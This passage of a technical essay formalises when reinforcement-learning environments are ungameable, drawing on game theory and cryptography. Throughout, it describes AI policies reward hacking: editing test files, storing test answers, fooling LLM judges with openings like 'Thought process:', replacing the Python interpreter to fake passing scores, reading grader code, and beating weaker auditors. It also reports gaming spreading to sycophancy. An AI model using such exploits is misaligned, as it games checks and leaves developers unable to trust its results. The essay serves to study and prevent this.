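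B(*t*, *q*) + ε.

Game theory has a similar condition, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) adapts this to players with limited computation. One of its examples is the game of chicken, in which each player either dares or backs down. If both back down, each gets 4. If only one backs down, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both dare, each gets 0. A trusted mediator can randomly pick one of the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, then tell each player only their own move. Each player then gets 10/3 on average, and neither can gain by disobeying.

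Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with an encrypted exchange of messages between the players. A player who broke the encryption would learn the other's move and could dare whenever the other backs down, raising their own average payoff to 11/3. Even a weak player might guess the key by luck, so following the protocol is not quite a Nash equilibrium. They therefore define a *computational Nash equilibrium*, in which both strategies run in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time strategy gains more than a negligible amount.

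A training environment is like a game with one player, since the grader has no interests of its own. The reward form adapts computational equilibrium to this case by replacing "polynomial" and "negligible" with fixed numbers. But allowing a small ε is harder to justify here. Halpern and Pass (2008) point out in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* that people may reasonably ignore a gain of ε because changing strategy takes effort. Reinforcement learning, however, will shift the policy toward a small gain in reward if the gain persists and can be distinguished from noise.

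*Feasible dominance* is a weaker idea from auction theory. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) study auctions so complicated that the auctioneer has to allocate the goods with an imperfect algorithm. Under their payment rule, a bidder gains from lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a better allocation. They represent what a bidder knows as a *revision function*, which gives the action the bidder would have preferred for some of the ways that others might act. An action is feasibly dominant if the revision function never gives a better one. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play chess for them. Alice's program is feasibly dominant if she knows of no program Bob could submit that would make her wish she had submitted a different one.

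Honest work is feasibly dominant by this standard for a policy that has not yet discovered an exploit, but it may stop being so after the next episode. Feasible dominance describes what one policy knows at one time, whereas the reward form covers whatever any searcher could discover within the budget. Nisan and Ronen looked for natural limits on computation that would make truth-telling an equilibrium, found none, and left the problem open. They also caution that, as far as they knew, other auctions designed to be hard to manipulate were hard only in the worst case, so manipulation might be easy in typical cases. The attack game avoids this weakness by measuring success over a random draw.

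Nisan and Ronen's auction removes most of the reason to lie. A bidder states its true values and may attach an *appeal*, a program that suggests a different input for the algorithm. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on both inputs and keeps whichever allocation is better by the stated values. Suppose a bidder values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each, and notices that the algorithm often finds a better allocation when the bidder hides its interest in single items. The bidder can suggest this in an appeal and benefit whenever the trick works, without lying. Nisan and Ronen prove that a bidder always has a feasibly dominant honest action if the auctioneer gives appeals enough time to run and the tricks the bidder knows exploit only the algorithm and not other bidders' appeals.

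Designers of a training environment could try something similar by giving a policy as much reward for reporting a flaw as it would get from exploiting it. The report would become an intended outcome and count towards B(*t*, *q*). The policy might then spend its time looking for flaws instead of doing the tasks.

### The simulation form

The simulation form compares the real environment with an ideal one that differs only in that its grader rewards only intended outcomes. The ideal environment doesn't have to be possible to build. The real environment is ungameable if an *imitator* in the ideal environment could match whatever reward a searcher gets in the real one. Cryptographers often prove security this way, and Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a small, complete example from software security.

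Dullien starts from the *intended machine*, the program that the developer meant to write. It has a definite set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual software imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can take on vastly more states. Some of these states represent states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. The rest are *weird states*, which have no meaning in the intended design.

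If an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the software keeps running and applies its ordinary operations to memory contents they were never meant for. The attacker's next inputs determine which operations run, so the attacker is in effect programming a new computer, the *weird machine*, with inputs as its instructions. An *exploit* is a program for this machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

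A coding environment fits this description fairly well. The intended machine for the median task gives a reward of 1 for a repaired function and 0 otherwise. The grader approximates this machine with a test file and a program that runs the tests. If the policy edits the test file, the environment enters a state that the intended machine does not have, and the grader's ordinary commands then return the reward.

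Dullien's example is a small password store that holds up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number. Whoever sends a stored password receives its secret, and the store deletes the pair. In the security game, the attacker chooses a program, and then the defender draws a random password and secret. The program may use the store both before and after the defender deposits the pair. The store is secure if a program that sends it *q* messages in total obtains the secret with probability at most *q*/2³², the same as by guessing.

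He then lets the attacker, once per game, stop the store at any moment and flip any one bit of memory outside seven protected cells. Whether this breaks the store depends on how the developer organised the memory.

One version keeps each pair in a cell of a linked list, together with a *pointer*, a number that gives the place in memory where the next pair begins. The attacker needs nine messages. It uses the first seven to store and withdraw its own pairs until two of them sit in the right places next to the defender's. It then flips a bit in a pointer, so that the pointer leads one position too far. On the eighth message, the store misreads one of the attacker's secrets as the password of a pair that doesn't exist. Deleting that pair overwrites the defender's password with a memory address, 12 in the example. The attacker can then give 12 as the password in its ninth message, without having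 to guess, and the store returns the defender's secret.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. Dullien proves that the bit flip gives an attacker almost no advantage here, because an attacker without it can imitate its effects. Suppose the flip changes one bit of a stored password. An attacker that knew the old password could have withdrawn the secret and stored it again under the new one, and an attacker that didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either. The imitator may have to put the pair back in the same position. It does this by filling up to 4,999 earlier positions with dummy pairs and removing them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 extra messages.

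A flip can still produce weird states, such as two pairs with the same password. The imitator handles these as well. It keeps the second pair under a spare password that neither side uses, and moves it to the shared password when the attack calls for it. In every case the imitator needs at most 10,000 extra steps, and it plays against a store in which each message is worth one guess. The attacker with the bit flip therefore succeeds with probability at most

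(*q* + 10,000)/2³².

For 1,000 messages this is about 1 in 390,000, whereas the attack on the linked list always works. Dullien instead states the conclusion as an advantage of less than one bit, or at most a doubling of the odds. This follows from the bound above once the attacker sends at least 10,000 messages. The proof also depends on having only one flip.

For each kind of change that a flip can make, the proof shows how to get the same effect by permitted means. It therefore covers every attacking program, as a reduction would.

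### What the imitator may know

In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into a general definition. A developer writes a component in a programming language with certain protections, and a compiler translates it into code that may lack some of them. They define an exploit as an attacking program that affects the translated component in a way that no program in the original language could affect the original component. For example, a web form might look up one user by number. If the translated version accepts text and an attacker enters "0 OR true", it prints the whole table of users, which the original could never do.

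Paykin and colleagues give the example of a login routine that contains the password "weird" and prints it when an attacker overfills a text field. They do not count this as an exploit, because a legitimate program could have printed the same text by containing the word "weird" itself. Their definition requires only that such a program exist, even if nobody could write it without already knowing the password.

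A training environment needs a stricter rule. Otherwise, for any task with a solution, one could point to an honest policy that has the solution stored in it, and every exploit would have an imitator. So the imitator must face the same restriction as the searcher and start without knowing what the designers will draw. An environment is ungameable in the simulation form if for every searcher with budget (*t*, *q*) there is an imitator that

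- has a budget only slightly larger, (*t* + Δ*t*, *q* + Δ*q*), and the same prior information, and
- collects the same rewards on the same tasks in the ideal environment, except with probability ε.

Dullien's imitator meets the condition. It sends at most 10,000 extra messages and uses only passwords that the attacker already knows.

If the grader gives only 0 or 1 and accepts every intended outcome, an environment that satisfies the search form also satisfies the simulation form. The searcher can be its own imitator, because its rewards in the two environments differ only if it uses an exploit. The simulation form implies the reward form with a slightly larger budget for the honest competitor, because the imitator is an intended policy.

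The reverse does not hold. Suppose each episode offers a routine repair and a very hard one, with time for only one, and each gives a reward of 1. Honest policies can do only the routine repair, but a searcher finds an exploit that gets the reward for the hard one. Both receive 1, so the environment passes the reward form, but it fails the simulation form because no honest policy could get the reward for the hard repair. If the designers later double that reward, the exploit receives twice as much as honest work and the environment fails the reward form too.

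Halpern and Pass prove a result of this kind for protocols that replace a trusted mediator. Under mild assumptions, such a protocol preserves the players' equilibrium in every game, including games where computation lowers a player's payoff, if and only if it satisfies a strict simulation condition in which the simulator uses about as much computation as the attacker. So the simulation form suits designers who expect to change the rewards or the mix of tasks, and the reward form is enough if both will stay fixed.

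### Separate limits on computation, attempts and access

Dullien's bound does not depend on *t*. The attacker may compute for as long as it likes, because nothing it gets from the store lets it test a guess in private. It is limited by the number of messages and by its *access*, meaning what it can read and change. It cannot read memory, and it can flip only one bit, which must be outside the protected cells.

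A policy's chance of exploiting the forgotten test mode depends heavily on what it can access. Suppose the secret string has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the policy learns only its rewards, 1,000 graded episodes give it at most a 1 in 4.3 million chance of finding the string. If it can also read the grader's source code, and the code contains a *hash* of the string (a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string but hard to reverse), the policy can test guesses by hashing them itself. Hashing a billion guesses gives it a 23% chance of finding the string, which it can then use in a single graded episode. If the code contains the string itself, the policy can read it without guessing.

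A limit on graded episodes therefore protects an environment only if the policy cannot test exploits outside those episodes. Many coding environments let the policy run programs, and a policy that can see part of the grader may be able to build its own copy. Anyone who claims that an environment is ungameable should state what the policy can read, change and run, as well as *t* and *q*.

Computation during training and computation during an episode also play different roles. Halpern and Pass count the computation used to run a program against players, but not the computation needed to find the best program, which they assume players already know. A policy's developers have to supply both, and a search that uses a lot of computation may produce an exploit that needs very little to run.

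### Tasks that are too hard

If no intended policy within the budget can do a task, B(*t*, *q*) is zero and every reward comes from an exploit. If graders also give only 0 or 1, all three forms require exploits to be rare. But even a small ε may be too large, because what reinforcement learning reinforces depends on the share of successes that are exploits.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this share in mathematics problems. If an attempt is right with probability *a*, and the grader accepts a wrong attempt with probability *d*, then the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is

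(1 − *a*)*d* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*).

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model solves half of the problems, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model solves only one problem in a thousand, 91% are wrong. More sampling makes such hard tasks more prominent in training. A single attempt passes only 1.1% of the time, but at least one of 64 attempts passes about 51% of the time, and an accepted answer is still 91% likely to be wrong. To keep wrong answers a small share of those rewarded, the false-acceptance rate ε has to be small compared with the rate at which the model solves the task correctly.

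### Exploits that pay the same as honest work

In the median task, a policy might either repair the function or store the four test answers, and both would take equal effort and earn a reward of 1. This environment fails the search form completely, because a searcher can find the exploit every time. It passes the other two forms with ε = 0, because an honest repair earns as much as the exploit.

Equal pay does not stop exploits from spreading. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a grader that accepts some wrong answers. The average reward is the total rate of acceptance, however it divides between correct answers and exploits, so training can shift from one to the other without any difference in pay. Let **g**, **e** and **r** be the directions in which changes to the model's weights raise the logarithm of the probability of correct answers,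 exploits and rejected answers, and let *x* be the current share of exploits among accepted answers. In their idealised model of training, this share grows exactly when

(**e** − **g**) · (**g** − **r**) + *x* |**e** − **g**|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with *x*, because common exploits contribute more to each update.

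Suppose the model can give only one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each controlled by its own parameter. The first term of the formula is then −1 and |**e** − **g**|² is 2, so the exploit's share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. If the model begins with 10% correct answers, 80% exploits and 10% rejected answers, training increases its reward but makes correct answers rarer.

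The shift slows as the grader accepts more of the model's answers and stops when it accepts all of them, but by then training may already have made the exploit dominant. Designers who need honest behaviour, and not only a tie in reward, therefore need the search form.

### Exploits that cost more than honest work

Suppose an honest repair takes one unit of computation and the exploit takes 100, for the same reward. With a budget below 100 units, the environment passes the search form. Above that, it fails because some searcher can produce the exploit, even though a policy would gain nothing by using it instead of the honest repair. The reward and simulation forms are more useful here, since the honest repair earns the same reward with a hundredth of the computation.

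This changes if honest work sometimes fails. A policy that repairs 60% of its programs and has computation left over could use the exploit on the other 40% and earn full reward. The environment then fails the reward form by 0.4. So an exploit that takes a lot of computation is harmless only if honest work can earn the same reward on the same tasks, or if the budget is too small for the policy to use the exploit where honest work fails.

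### What a reward tie requires

A reward tie between gaming and intended work is close to the reward form with ε = 0. An environment that passes at the final budget of a training run can still be gamed earlier in the run. Suppose a model could eventually learn to do 95% of its tasks honestly, but early in training it can do only 40% and can already find an exploit that raises its reward to 90%. The exploit earns less than the best intended policy at the final budget, but it more than doubles the reward at the early budget, so training will reinforce it before the model has learned the honest skills.

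A game from Halpern and Pass shows the same effect. A player sees a random odd number and can say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining pays $1. Their own point is that declining can be the best choice when finding the answer takes a lot of computation. Roughly 1 in 35 odd numbers of about 100 bits is prime, so always answering "composite" without looking loses about $27 on average.

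Larger numbers are less often prime. Only about 1 in 3,500 odd 10,000-bit numbers is prime, so a player who always answers "composite" earns about $1.71 on average. This is an exploit if the intended outcome is an answer based on a real test. A player with too little computation for the test can honestly earn only the $1 for declining, so the exploit gains $0.71. A player with enough computation can test the number and earn almost $2, so the exploit gains nothing. More computation makes the game *less* gameable in the reward form because it improves the honest alternative. This cannot happen in the search form, because a searcher with a larger budget can always do what a searcher with a smaller one did.

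A tie during training therefore requires a very small ε and a reward form that holds at every budget the training run passes through. In a simple model of selection, each update multiplies the ratio of the gaming policy to the honest policy by 1 plus the difference in their rewards. Over 10,000 updates, a difference of 0.001 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000, while a difference of one in a billion changes it by 0.001%, which is effectively a tie. Real training is noisier, but a useful ε has to be well below one divided by the number of updates.

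### Why the result is a curve

Let ε(*t*, *q*) be the smallest ε at which the environment passes for budget (*t*, *q*). For Dullien's array, it is at most (*q* + 10,000)/2³², a bound that grows slowly with the number of messages and does not depend on computation. For his linked list, it reaches 1 at nine messages. An ordinary test would not tell the two stores apart, because they behave identically in normal use.

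Two graders can produce very different curves under best-of-*n* sampling. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a trained model and a grader that ran the programs to each choose the best of up to 2,048 programs, then measured the true quality of the winner. With a single sample, the true score was 0.079 with either grader. When the grader ran the programs, the true score rose with every increase in sampling and reached 0.831. With the trained model, it peaked at around 512 samples and then fell to 0.104, while the score the model assigned kept rising.

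*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) relates such differences to the highest scores that right and wrong answers receive. With many samples, the selected answer comes from the very highest scores. More sampling keeps helping if most answers with those scores are right, even when very high scores are fairly common. If most are wrong, sampling eventually favours wrong answers, even if the grader is accurate on typical ones.

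Developers seldom measure this part of the curve. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, notes that researchers usually report how often a grader agrees with the correct verdict on attempts that nobody optimised against it. That agreement rate describes the curve only near a search budget of zero. The field has done little work on how far a robot's policy can optimise against a grader before the score stops tracking the task.

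The shape of the curve determines how well a claim holds up as hardware and models improve. Halpern and Pass call an equilibrium *robust* to a given speedup if it remains an approximate equilibrium when the players' computers become faster by up to that amount. If a searcher can only guess at a random secret, its chance of success grows no faster than its budget, so a slightly longer secret offsets a larger budget. But if an exploit takes a fixed amount of reasoning to work out, a model may be certain to find it even though its predecessor could not.

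## Why an exploit in a fixed environment costs nothing once known

A limit on a policy's computation cannot make a fixed environment ungameable if the environment has a short exploit. Suppose a sequence of actions *x* earns full reward without the intended outcome, and performing it takes *c* units of computation. A policy that performs *x* in every episode does no searching and succeeds in its first graded episode with probability 1. A definition that covers every policy within a budget has to cover this one, so ε is 1 for any budget of at least *c* units and one episode, however hard it was to discover *x*. Even the environment with the forgotten test mode fails the definition, because a policy needs only 16 bytes to store the 128-bit string.

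Such policies can be tiny in practice too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. In one of their training runs, the policy's answers shrank to short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct. When they tested this grader on two collections of general questions, it accepted "Thought process:" alone 67% and 68% of the time, so a policy can exploit it without reading the question.

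### Collisions that nobody knows

Cryptographers met the same problem with hash functions. A *collision* is a pair of different strings with the same hash, and many systems are secure only if nobody can find one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes. There are twice as many 257-bit strings as possible hashes, so collisions must exist. A program that contains one and prints it would be short and fast. The claim that no fast program outputs a collision is therefore false for SHA-256, and for every fixed hash function that shortens its input. Yet nobody is known to have found a collision in SHA-256, and people rely on it.

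The usual solution is to define security for a family of hash functions. A public key picks one function from the family, and the attacker must choose a program before anyone draws the key. No short program can contain a collision for every function in a large family. The attack game in the previous section follows the same order for the same reason. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this definition does not describe the hash functions people use. SHA-1, for example, is a single function that NIST published without claiming to have drawn it at random.

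Rogaway keeps the function fixed and changes what the theorems claim. A typical theorem has the form "if there is an efficient attack on this protocol, then there is an efficient program that finds collisions". For a fixed function, this gives no evidence that the protocol is secure, because such a program exists either way. Rogaway instead asks for an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision.

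Digital signatures give a simple example. To sign a long document, people usually compute its hash and sign that. Suppose an attacker obtains signatures on documents of its choice and then forges a signature on a new one. If the new document has the same hash as one of the earlier documents, the two form a collision. Otherwise, the attacker has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Hence

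Pr[forgery] ≤ Pr[collision] + Pr[break of the underlying scheme],

where the procedure runs the attacker and outputs whichever of the two it has produced. If nobody can find a collision or break the underlying scheme, nobody can forge signatures. Rogaway points out that this kind of guarantee is about what people can do at the time. If it takes a century for anyone to solve the hard problem, the protocol is safe for that century.

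### Training as the searcher

The problem extends beyond hash functions. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, show that standard definitions of security count the work of running an attack but not the work of finding it. One of their examples is an attack on AES, a standard cipher, with a 128-bit key. The attack takes about 2⁸⁶ steps, far fewer than trying all the keys, but it uses tables that take about 2¹²⁸ steps to prepare. It poses no danger to users, since preparing the tables takes as much work as trying every key. A definition that covers every program with that running time still has to count this attack.

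Bernstein and Lange propose to measure security against a program B that prints an attack program A. They limit the computation both programs use and also the size of B, so that B can't contain a finished attack. This fits reinforcement learning, where the training process corresponds to B and the policy it produces corresponds to A. A tiny policy that performs an exploit then counts against an environment only if some training process within the limits could produce it.

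The size limit is harder to transfer. Bernstein and Lange think their definition of collision resistance is meaningful for hashes longer than about a megabyte, but leave shorter ones such as SHA-512 as an open problem. A large language model begins reinforcement learning with many gigabytes of weights, whereas the exploit in the median task takes a few lines of code. No realistic limit on the model's size would make it too small to store such an exploit. The important question is whether the weights already contain information about the environment's flaws.

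Cryptographers call this kind of information *advice*. The attacker receives it before the attack without having to compute it, and it may depend on anything already fixed but not on secrets drawn later. A *uniform* attacker, by contrast, is a single program that must work for systems of every size without advice tailored to each. *Non Uniform Computation*, a set of teaching notes, explains that advice represents precomputation, in which an attacker makes a large effort once so that many later attacks are easy, but acknowledges that it can make attackers unreasonably powerful. Koblitz and Menezes (2012) go further in *Another look at non-uniformity*, calling the model unnatural and undesirable for practical security proofs.

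Much of the trouble comes from advice that exists mathematically but that nobody could compute, such as a collision in SHA-256. In a training environment, however, someone may already have found the exploit. Pretraining data can include public reports of it. A policy may also have found it in an earlier training run, and developers may start the next run from that policy's weights or train a new model on its attempts.

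A few bits of advice can make a rare exploit reliable. If an attacker without advice succeeds with probability at most *p*, an attacker with *S* bits of advice succeeds with probability at most 2^S × *p*, because the attacker without advice could guess all *S* bits and be right with probability 2^−S. An exploit that a policy finds once in a million attempts can therefore become certain with only 20 bits of advice, less than three characters of ordinary text. For the 128-bit test mode, a 50% chance of success requires at least 127 bits, nearly the whole string.

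### What carries over between environments

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much descriptions of published exploits help models cheat. They instructed three models to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. In some attempts, they also gave the models descriptions of eight published exploits, such as replacing the Python interpreter with a program that records a passing score. The descriptions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of successful cheating from 43.5% to 88.2% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5's from 69.9% to 95.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 23.2%. On KernelBench, where models try to write faster programs for graphics processors, hints helped GPT-5.6-Sol slightly, but the other two models cheated successfully less often with them.

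The Terminal Bench hints stopped helping once Zeng and colleagues moved the grader to a separate container. Success rates with hints fell to between 3% and 18%, below the rates without hints, perhaps because the models spent their effort on exploits that no longer worked. But the environments still had flaws, and models that could read the new grader's code succeeded in 78% to 96% of attempts. Changing an environment can therefore make old hints useless while leaving many flaws that new hints could describe.

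Other advice applies to many environments. The models in *Maco-RL* copied existing solutions in two training environments and two benchmarks. In one of the benchmarks, FeatureBench, a model recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the resulting import errors. These cases don't show whether the models reused a trick they had learned in one environment or rediscovered it in each. Either way, a policy that has learned to look for leftover copies has an advantage in all four.

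Training can also teach a model a general tendency to cheat, or skill at cheating, that is not tied to a particular exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned reward hacking in a small testbed also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They cheated less often on harder problems from LeetCode, where cheating is more difficult. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between quite different kinds of gaming. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

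Skill at finding exploits seems to transfer as well. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models trained to find loopholes in systems of rules. The best version trained only on historical regulation found more of the loopholes in two unfamiliar sets than models trained directly on those sets, by over 15 percentage points. Picking the best of several versions inflates this result, and EleutherAI had difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to carry exploits from one problem to another, which suggests that transfer varies between models. Still, a policy can already be practised at finding exploits when it encounters a new environment.

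### From a rare accident to a habit

A policy without advice can still come across an exploit by chance. Suppose each episode contains the exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *N* episodes contain it *pN* times on average, and the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*pN*).

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *N* = 10⁷ episodes, the exploit appears ten times on average, and the probability of missing it is e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 in 100,000. For *p* = 2⁻⁸⁰ and the same number of episodes, the probability that it appears at all is about 8 in 10¹⁸.

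Dividing the episodes among several developers does not change the total. If ten developers each run a million episodes in the same environment, each has a 37% chance of missing the one-in-a-million exploit, but the chance that all ten miss it is about 5 in 100,000. Once one developer finds the exploit and publishes a description, that description can reach the other developers' next models as advice.

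Once the policy finds an exploit, training reinforces it. As a simple model, suppose each appearance of the exploit doubles its probability, so that 20 appearances raise it from one in a million to nearly 1. The average wait is a million episodes for the first appearance, half a million for the second, a quarter of a million for the third, and so on, for a total of about two million. On average, then, the exploit's probability gets close to 1 after about twice as many episodes as the exploit took to first appear, which is well within a run of ten million episodes.

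The model makes several assumptions:

- every appearance has the same effect, and nothing reduces the exploit's probability in between
- the exploit works on every task
- nobody notices it and intervenes.

The first assumption matters a lot. If each appearance raises the probability by only 10%, takeover requires about 145 appearances and about 11 million episodes, which is slightly more episodes than the run contains. Updates that reward honest work may also make the exploit rarer between appearances. An exploit that works on only one task in a thousand can appear only when that task comes up, and it can spread to other tasks only if the policy tries it there and it works.

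*SimHack* (2026) presents a more detailed simulation, which predicts, before reinforcement learning begins, when reward hacking will become detectable. The simulation correctly predicted how the onset would shift when developers changed the number of attempts, the learning rate or the size of the model. In the doubling model, the number of attempts affects how soon an exploit appears, and the learning rate affects how fast it spreads. *SimHack* recommends its simulation mainly for comparing the risks of different training set-ups, not for reproducing every detail of a run. The doubling model makes much cruder assumptions, so it can't predict when hacking will become detectable in a real run.

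### Drawing a new environment every time

The family of hash functions suggests the repair that the attack game already uses, in which the designers draw an environment E_k, with a fresh secret *k*, only after the opponent has chosen the searcher. A built-in exploit must then work without knowledge of *k*. Since the searcher can always try one fixed sequence of actions *x*, the family can be ungameable in the search form only if, for every *x*,

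Pr[*x* is an exploit in E_k] ≤ ε,

where the probability is over the draw of *k*. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a searcher may also adapt its actions to what it observes.

If *k* determines the test lists in the median task, a function with four stored answers satisfies the condition. However, ending the program early works for every *k*, so the family fails. Randomising the tests removes only the exploits that depend on them.

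Zeng and colleagues describe a real case where changing the inputs was the right repair. The task was to write a faster program for averaging the numbers in a large array. The grader checked the result of every timed run but supplied the same array each time. An attacking model computed the answer once, stored it, and returned it in the timed runs. The repaired grader supplied a different array for every run, and the model's next three attacks failed. Zeng and colleagues first had to make four other repairs to this task, for flaws that new arrays would not have fixed. One of these flaws let the submitted program modify the reference program used to check it.

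Zhao and colleagues tested graders on five collections of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge, so the question and the reference answer kept changing. Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B still marked the answer "Thought process:" as correct 60% to 90% of the time. Randomising the questions further would not fix this flaw in the grader, because the exploit does not depend on the question.

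Choosing the grader at random is not enough either if the candidates share a weakness. On one of the question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the phrase 67% of the time, LLaMA3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 29%. If a designer picked one of the three at random for each answer, the chosen grader would still accept the phrase 56% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues instead repaired the grader. They took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to the training data. The resulting graders accepted almost none of the ten phrases and symbols tested, even though the added examples did not include them. This is good evidence of resistance to empty openings, but the test doesn't cover every phrase that might fool a grader. Zhao and colleagues leave phrases from later in an answer, such as those that signal self-checking, to future work.

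Adding tasks can even make a shared flaw easier to find. KernelBench tasks all use a similar grading structure, so Zeng and colleagues let their attacking model read notes about exploits that had worked on other tasks. If an exploit works on every task, finding it on one is enough to use it on all of them, and episodes on any task count towards *N*.

### Keeping the searcher ignorant

Designers could instead leave the environment fixed and limit the advice by keeping the environment private, removing discussions of it from pretraining data, and starting from weights that have never trained on it. These measures help against known exploits, but nobody can measure *S* for a real model. General knowledge of how Python test programs work is advice about every environment that uses them, and removing it would make the model a worse programmer.

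Even perfect secrecy at the start would not last. An episode with a reward of 0 or 1 can give the training process up to one bit of information about the grader, so ten million episodes can give it up to ten million bits, and 20 may be enough. A limit on advice is most reliable when the designers draw a secret after the searcher has received all its advice. The weights then contain no information about the secret, although they may still encode a flaw that doesn't depend on it.

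### Turning exploits into solutions

Rogaway's approach needs no random draw and no limit on advice. For a fixed environment, it requires an explicit procedure that turns any exploit into a solution of a well-studied problem. Suppose a policy has to restore a damaged file. The designers keep the original where the policy cannot reach it, and the grader accepts any file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the policy passes with a different file, the two files are a collision. A tiny policy with such a file built in exists mathematically, but a training run that produced it would in effect have found a collision.

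The strongest version of Rogaway's approach requires only access to the attacker, not an understanding of how it works. The attacker could be a sealed device or a person's brain, so the approach also works for a trained model whose reasoning nobody can follow. If the model cheats in the file task, the designers can extract the collision by comparing its file with the original. But confidence that the model won't cheat depends on the assumption that nobody can find collisions, and Rogaway offers no way to recognise hash functions that will resist future attacks.

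Bernstein and Lange raise the more technical objection that nobody has defined what makes a procedure "explicitly given". The definition would have to include the procedures used in ordinary security proofs but exclude worthless ones, such as a procedure that ignores the attack and prints a collision built into it. They doubt that one definition can do both.

For training environments, the greater limitation is that the procedure has to convert *every* exploit. In the file task, it produces a collision only from exploits that submit a wrong file to a working grader. A policy that overwrites the stored hash, or makes the grader exit early with a success signal, gets the reward without producing a collision.

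## What a weaker auditor's failed search shows about a stronger policy

No reduction covers a policy that overwrites the stored hash, so the designers of the file task have to look for such flaws themselves. An *auditor* is a person or model that searches an environment for exploits before anyone trains on it. If the auditors search hard and find nothing, the designers would like to conclude that the policy will find nothing either.

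Part of the difficulty is statistical. If an auditor makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, its true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. Three failures leave room for a rate of 63%, because an auditor who succeeds 63% of the time still fails three times running in 5% of cases. It takes about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. In a run of ten million episodes, even an exploit that rare is likely to turn up.

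An auditor can also come across an exploit without recognising it. Rajan cites a test in which a language model judged whether repair patches for SWE-bench Verified were malicious, and it was right only 55.4% of the time.

More attempts and better judgement do not help if the policy can find exploits that the auditor cannot. In Rajan's audit, the weaker model found no exploit in 38 tasks, but on average the stronger model could exploit at least 17 of them.

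The designers' conclusion would be sound if the auditors could find any exploit that the policy can find within its search budget. Whether they can depends on the environment. A tool from cryptography shows that in some environments the auditors would find none of these exploits, however many auditors there are.

### An exploit that more auditors cannot reach

A *time-lock puzzle* takes very little work to make and a long, fixed amount of work to solve. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main theorem on a construction from 1996. The maker multiplies two large secret primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, then picks a random number *r* and a number of steps *T*. To find the solution, one starts from *r* and squares *T* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

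*r*^(2^*T*) mod *n*.

Anyone who knows the primes, as the maker does, can replace the exponent 2^*T* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *T* = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone without the primes would square ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and get 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. With numbers this small, anyone can spot the cycle or factor 77, but real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

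Suppose the grader in the median task displays a fresh puzzle at the start of each episode and gives full reward for either solving the puzzle or repairing the function. Let *T* be 10¹², and suppose the best available hardware does ten million squarings a second. The grader can solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second because it made the puzzle. A policy without the primes needs 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. If episodes last two days, a policy with fast enough hardware can collect the reward every time without repairing the function.

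A thousand auditors who each spend an hour on an episode use far more computation in total than this policy uses in one. But each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the auditors cannot divide the chain among themselves. Each gets less than 4% of the way, and their chance of guessing the solution is practically zero. The puzzle depends on *sequential time*, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, and adding auditors does not help with that. The curve ε(*t*, *q*) therefore stays near 0 until the searcher has enough sequential time, and then jumps to 1.

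This relies on the hardness assumption that nobody without the primes can speed up repeated squaring by much. Decades of experience support it, but nobody has proved it, and a quantum computer could find the primes. Newer time-lock puzzles use a different problem that may resist quantum computers. The formal definition is also weaker than the example, because it covers only solvers whose sequential time is below *T*^*c*, for some constant *c* less than 1. If *c* were 0.9, the limit would be about 6 × 10¹⁰ squarings, or an hour and three-quarters on the hardware above.

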